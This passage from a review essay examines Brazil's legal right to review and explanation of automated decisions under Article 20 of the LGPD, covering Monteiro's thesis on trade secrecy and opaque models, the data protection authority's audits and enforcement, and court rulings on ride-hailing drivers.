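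The lower house has been slow to act. Its president, Hugo Motta, said in June 2026 that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the lower house was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

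A separate bill on the rights of AI consumers also includes human review of automated decisions. The lower house's science and technology committee approved the bill in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If Congress passes either bill, the president could veto its human review provision, as Bolsonaro did in 2019, and supporters would again have to win an override vote in both chambers.

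## Explanation, audit and enforcement by the data protection authority

A bank can review a decision without helping the applicant understand why it went against them. The last two chapters of Monteiro's thesis address this problem. Chapter 4 covers the obstacles to a usable explanation: trade secrecy, systems that even specialists struggle to interpret, people's limited ability to follow what companies tell them, and weak institutions. Chapter 5 sets out his remedies.

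### Trade secrecy

Brazilian law gives nobody an exclusive right over an algorithm as such, so a competitor who discovers how one works can use the same method. Companies therefore keep their algorithms secret, relying on Brazil's industrial property law and on TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Monteiro accepts that they have something to protect, and gives the example of the American retailer Target, whose analysts found a way to identify pregnant customers. Trying to win those customers was a business strategy, and rivals could have copied it if Target had published its method.

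Monteiro's objection concerns predictions about individuals. A bank may record that a customer is on a register of defaulters, and also calculate that the customer has a 70% chance of defaulting. The customer can check the register entry and ask for a correction under Article 18 of the LGPD, but nobody can check the prediction against the facts. To judge whether it is reliable, the customer would have to know the data and the statistical method, which the bank treats as secret. Monteiro thinks this secrecy rests on an assumption that such figures are only the company's opinion, which he rejects because companies and governments use them to decide who gets credit, a visa or a job.

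He also counts 14 references to trade secrecy in the LGPD, compared with one in the much longer GDPR, and attributes the difference largely to business lobbying. The GDPR's reference is in a recital, which adds that secrecy does not excuse a company from providing information. The count is a crude measure, since one broad exception can limit transparency more than a dozen narrow ones. But Article 20 itself contains an exception for trade secrets, and its scope is undefined.

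### Opaque systems and the people who must understand them

Access to the code would not be enough. Monteiro follows the American researcher Jenna Burrell, who points out that most people cannot read code and that some machine-learning systems are opaque even to their developers. One of her examples is a spam filter that weights each word by how strongly it is associated with spam. The method is easy to understand, but it is hard to say why the filter rejected a particular e-mail, because the same word may count differently in another context.

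Some computer scientists try to explain such systems without examining their internal workings. Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues developed LORE, a method that derives a simple rule to explain a single decision by comparing the system's inputs and outputs. They tested it on data from COMPAS, American software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter warn that explanations of single decisions can mislead people about the system as a whole. They prefer to give people a wider set of information that includes contrastive explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the result to change.

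Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would rather avoid opaque systems when the stakes are high. She argues that an explanation added afterwards is a simplification and may be wrong about a particular case, and that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. She would forbid companies to use an opaque model when an interpretable one is available. Monteiro calls the merits of her work indisputable but thinks she neglects how people come to understand things. A loan applicant may not understand an interpretable model either, so someone still has to explain it.

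That is true, but it doesn't refute Rudin's main point, which is that an expert can check whether the explanation of an interpretable model is correct. If the model is opaque, the bank may send a clear and helpful letter that misdescribes what its software did, and neither the applicant nor the bank would necessarily notice.

Monteiro is more interested in whether the recipient understands the letter, and for him an explanation succeeds only if they do. He points to Brazilians who could not use their emergency aid during the pandemic because they had no internet access, and to smartphone owners who know only a few apps. He writes that companies should therefore prepare different explanations for different audiences and ask for feedback to check that people understood them, because otherwise the right to explanation is a legal fiction.

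### An audit that may never happen

Trade secrecy would matter less if the ANPD regularly audited the systems that companies refuse to explain, but Article 20 §2 allows these audits without requiring them. Monteiro reports two problems that Mulholland and Frajhof see with this. First, a company can claim secrecy, expecting that no audit will follow. Second, the ANPD can use this power only when a company withholds information, so an applicant who receives a vague explanation may have less protection than one who receives none. Monteiro agrees that companies could exploit this loophole and that it could seriously weaken the right.

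The second problem is smaller than it looks because Article 55-J, added by the 2019 law, gives the ANPD a general power to audit, which it can use on a bank that answers vaguely. But the ANPD does not have to use that power in any particular case, so the first problem remains.

Audits also require expertise, and Monteiro considers a specialised technical staff a necessary feature of a data protection authority, along with independence and autonomy. When checking for discrimination, for example, an auditor will rarely find a line of code that mentions race, and may instead have to compare thousands of results to work out whether a variable such as the applicant's postcode is acting as a proxy for race.

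Monteiro found little encouragement in Europe's experience. He cites a survey of 79 data protection authorities by Charles Raab and Ivan Szekely, in which most respondents rated the authorities' technical expertise between 5 and 7 out of 10. Those who gave low marks mainly blamed a lack of money, then difficulty finding qualified people. Monteiro also reports a moderate risk that companies will mislead authorities about technology, but his evidence for this is an audience vote at a conference. The figures he takes from the campaign group Access Now are stronger evidence. By May 2019, European authorities had issued 231 fines and received 144,376 complaints, and only nine of 30 authorities said they were happy with their resources.

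When Monteiro finished his thesis in 2021, the ANPD was part of the Presidency of the Republic and depended on the Presidency's budget. It could not create new posts, so it borrowed staff from other public bodies. Bolsonaro had also vetoed a provision that would have let it charge fees. Monteiro expected its first years to be difficult.

### What Monteiro proposes

His remedies mostly use tools already in the LGPD. He bases them on informational due process, an idea he takes from American debates about procedural justice. The idea is that whoever judges people through their data owes them procedural guarantees, including an explanation, much as a court does.

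The starting point is demonstrable responsibility, Monteiro's term for the controller's duty to show that its processing complies with the law. He wants companies to account for their systems both to the authorities and to the people affected. The other tools give them something to show:

- **Impact reports.** The company assesses a system's risks to people's rights. Monteiro would also use the assessment to decide what an explanation of that system has to include.
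- **Explainability by design.** Developers plan for explanation from the start, just as the LGPD already expects them to plan for privacy.
- **Audits.** The ANPD can examine a system, but companies can also audit their own systems to find problems before they harm anyone.

These tools partly address the objection about trade secrets, since a company can show an auditor things it would not publish. Explainability by design also brings Monteiro closer to Rudin than his criticism of her suggests, because a developer who must plan for explanation has good reason to choose an interpretable model.

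Monteiro then combines the tools in a framework for deciding what kind of explanation a company owes, based on how risky and opaque the system is and who will receive the explanation. He considers both the information provided and whether the recipient can understand it, and he distinguishes explanations given before a decision from those given afterwards.

A hypothetical home loan refusal illustrates how this might work. The risk is high, because the refusal may leave the applicant unable to buy a home. The opacity depends on the bank's model. If the bank uses a scorecard that adds points for income and deducts them for missed payments, it can show exactly where the applicant lost points. If it uses a neural network, it may only be able to approximate the reasons, and it should at least test whether the approximation matches what the network does. Because the risk is high, the bank might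 do better to switch to the scorecard.

Before anyone applies, the bank could publish the main factors it considers and the sources of its data. After a refusal, the applicant needs reasons they can act on. The bank might tell them in a letter that it counted an unpaid phone bill of R$4,000 against them, and that it would have approved the loan without it. If the bill belongs to someone else, the applicant can then dispute it. An ANPD auditor could learn almost nothing about discrimination from that letter. The auditor would need refusal rates for different groups, the model's training data and access to the model itself, which would be of little use to the applicant.

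Matching the explanation to its recipient is the most useful part of the framework. It also eases the conflict with trade secrecy, because the applicant can contest the phone bill without seeing the bank's formula. The Superior Court of Justice made a similar distinction in its credit-score rulings, which let companies keep their formulas and statistical models secret.

The framework's weak point is the assessment of risk and opacity. A company that rates its own system has an incentive to call it simple and harmless, because that would reduce its obligations. Someone has to check the rating, so the framework depends on the institutions that Monteiro describes as weak in the previous chapter.

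### The ANPD's record

Monteiro wanted the ANPD to settle whether a right to explanation exists and how far it extends, whether a person must carry out the review, and how far trade secrecy limits what companies must disclose. In its 2021–2022 agenda, the authority scheduled work on data subjects' rights for the first half of 2022.

The authority's main step on Article 20 came on 15 May 2025, when it published Technical Note 12/2025. According to Furtado's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*, the note summarises 124 contributions from companies, civil society organisations, academics and public institutions. A common concern was that automated decisions on credit, employment or digital profiles can seriously affect people's autonomy, equality and privacy. Many contributors stressed transparency, explainability and human oversight. They said human review, where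 the law requires it, should be more than symbolic, and several wanted the reviewer to be able to understand the system's reasoning and reverse its decision if necessary. These views are close to what Monteiro and the writers he cites had argued, but the note only summarises them and does not bind any company.

In September 2026 the ANPD (2026) was consulting the public on its agenda for 2027 and 2028, with AI and data subjects' rights among the topics. Queiroz (2026) reported in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD com 78% dos processos sancionadores sem conclusão* that the agency's first president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, left office two months later with essential LGPD regulations still pending.

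The authority has become much more active in enforcement. By November 2025 it had opened three times as many supervisory proceedings as in all of 2024, according to a law firm's review by Nunes, Sangoi and colleagues (2026). It received 4,956 complaints and petitions in the first half of 2025, more than 800 a month, well above the European Commission's figure of about 500. In August 2026 the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against TikTok for failing to protect the data of children and adolescents, which shows that it is willing to penalize a large company.

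Automated decisions have not been a visible part of this work. The sanction cases that Nunes and colleagues list concern security incidents, children's data and the use of sensitive data to build advertising profiles. The advertising case comes closest to Article 20, but the alleged violation is that the company lacked a proper legal basis for the profiling, and nobody is asking for a review of a decision. The ANPD may be looking at automated decisions in its supervisory proceedings, which include banks and generative AI, but these are confidential, so people who want to use Article 20 cannot yet learn from them. Queiroz also reports that 78% of the authority's sanction cases were unfinished when Ortunho left, with 28 under analysis.

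The ANPD's resources have improved since Monteiro described them. When it became an agency in 2025, it received authorisation for 200 permanent posts. It is also setting up an AI centre to train specialists and build the infrastructure for analysing AI systems, according to Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*. It still hires consultants for some of its work. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*, found five consultancy contracts of about R$82,800 each for studies on AI, children's data, digital advertising and online platforms. The article criticises the ANPD for outsourcing its core work, though a young agency might reasonably hire consultants while it recruits. Enforcing Article 20, however, requires staff who can analyse a bank's scoring model, and written studies cannot replace them.

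### What the courts have done

The LGPD lets people go to court, individually or collectively, without waiting for the ANPD. Public prosecutors and consumer bodies can also act. Collective cases suit discrimination claims, which a single applicant can seldom prove. Monteiro welcomes the wider access to justice but worries that courts will interpret the right to explanation in conflicting ways. Zanatta is more optimistic and thinks litigation can help build a culture of data protection. Britto Gaspar (2025), in *The personal data architecture of Brazil*, later raised a concern like Monteiro's, warning of jurisdictional disputes and fragmentation unless the ANPD responds promptly.

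Monteiro contrasts two cases about secret algorithms to show how courts can diverge. In 2018 prosecutors in Rio de Janeiro sued the travel site Decolar, alleging that it varied hotel prices and availability according to where customers were. The Superior Court of Justice decided in 2019 that the case should be public, except for the algorithm and any expert examination of it. In the other case, a driver claimed to be an employee of the ride-hailing company 99. A labour judge ordered an audit of how the company's algorithm distributed rides and set payments, but the company offered a settlement and the audit never took place.

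Both rulings kept the algorithm from the public but still allowed the court to have it examined, although Monteiro sees the first as favouring secrecy and the second as favouring transparency. The order in the Decolar case left room for an expert to examine the algorithm, and the labour judge sealed the proceedings. A judge could do the same when a bank invokes trade secrecy under Article 20, and the applicant would not have to depend on the ANPD's willingness to audit.

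The Superior Court of Justice applied Article 20 in 2024, in a case about a driver whom a ride-hailing app had removed. *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court held that the information behind the removal was personal data, and that automated decisions affecting someone's professional profile must respect transparency and the right to review. A platform may suspend a driver without notice if there is a risk to the platform or its users, but it must then give the driver access to the reasons and a chance to respond, and it may have to review the decision.

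This is close to informational due process in practice. The court applied the language of a fair hearing to a dispute between a driver and a private company, and treated the reasons as something the driver needs in order to respond. It also allowed the suspension to take effect before any review, a matter Article 20 does not address.

Lower courts still disagree about how to apply Article 20. Silva and colleagues collected more than 24,000 decisions that mention the LGPD, from October 2024 to October 2025, and analysed 5,555 of them in depth. They found two approaches. Some judges hold that a platform cannot block an account without first allowing a defence or human review, and they order it to reactivate the account and pay damages. In these cases the courts have brought back human review. Other judges award damages only if the driver can prove that they asked for a review. A driver who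 did not request one because they had never heard of Article 20 could therefore win damages in one court and lose in another.
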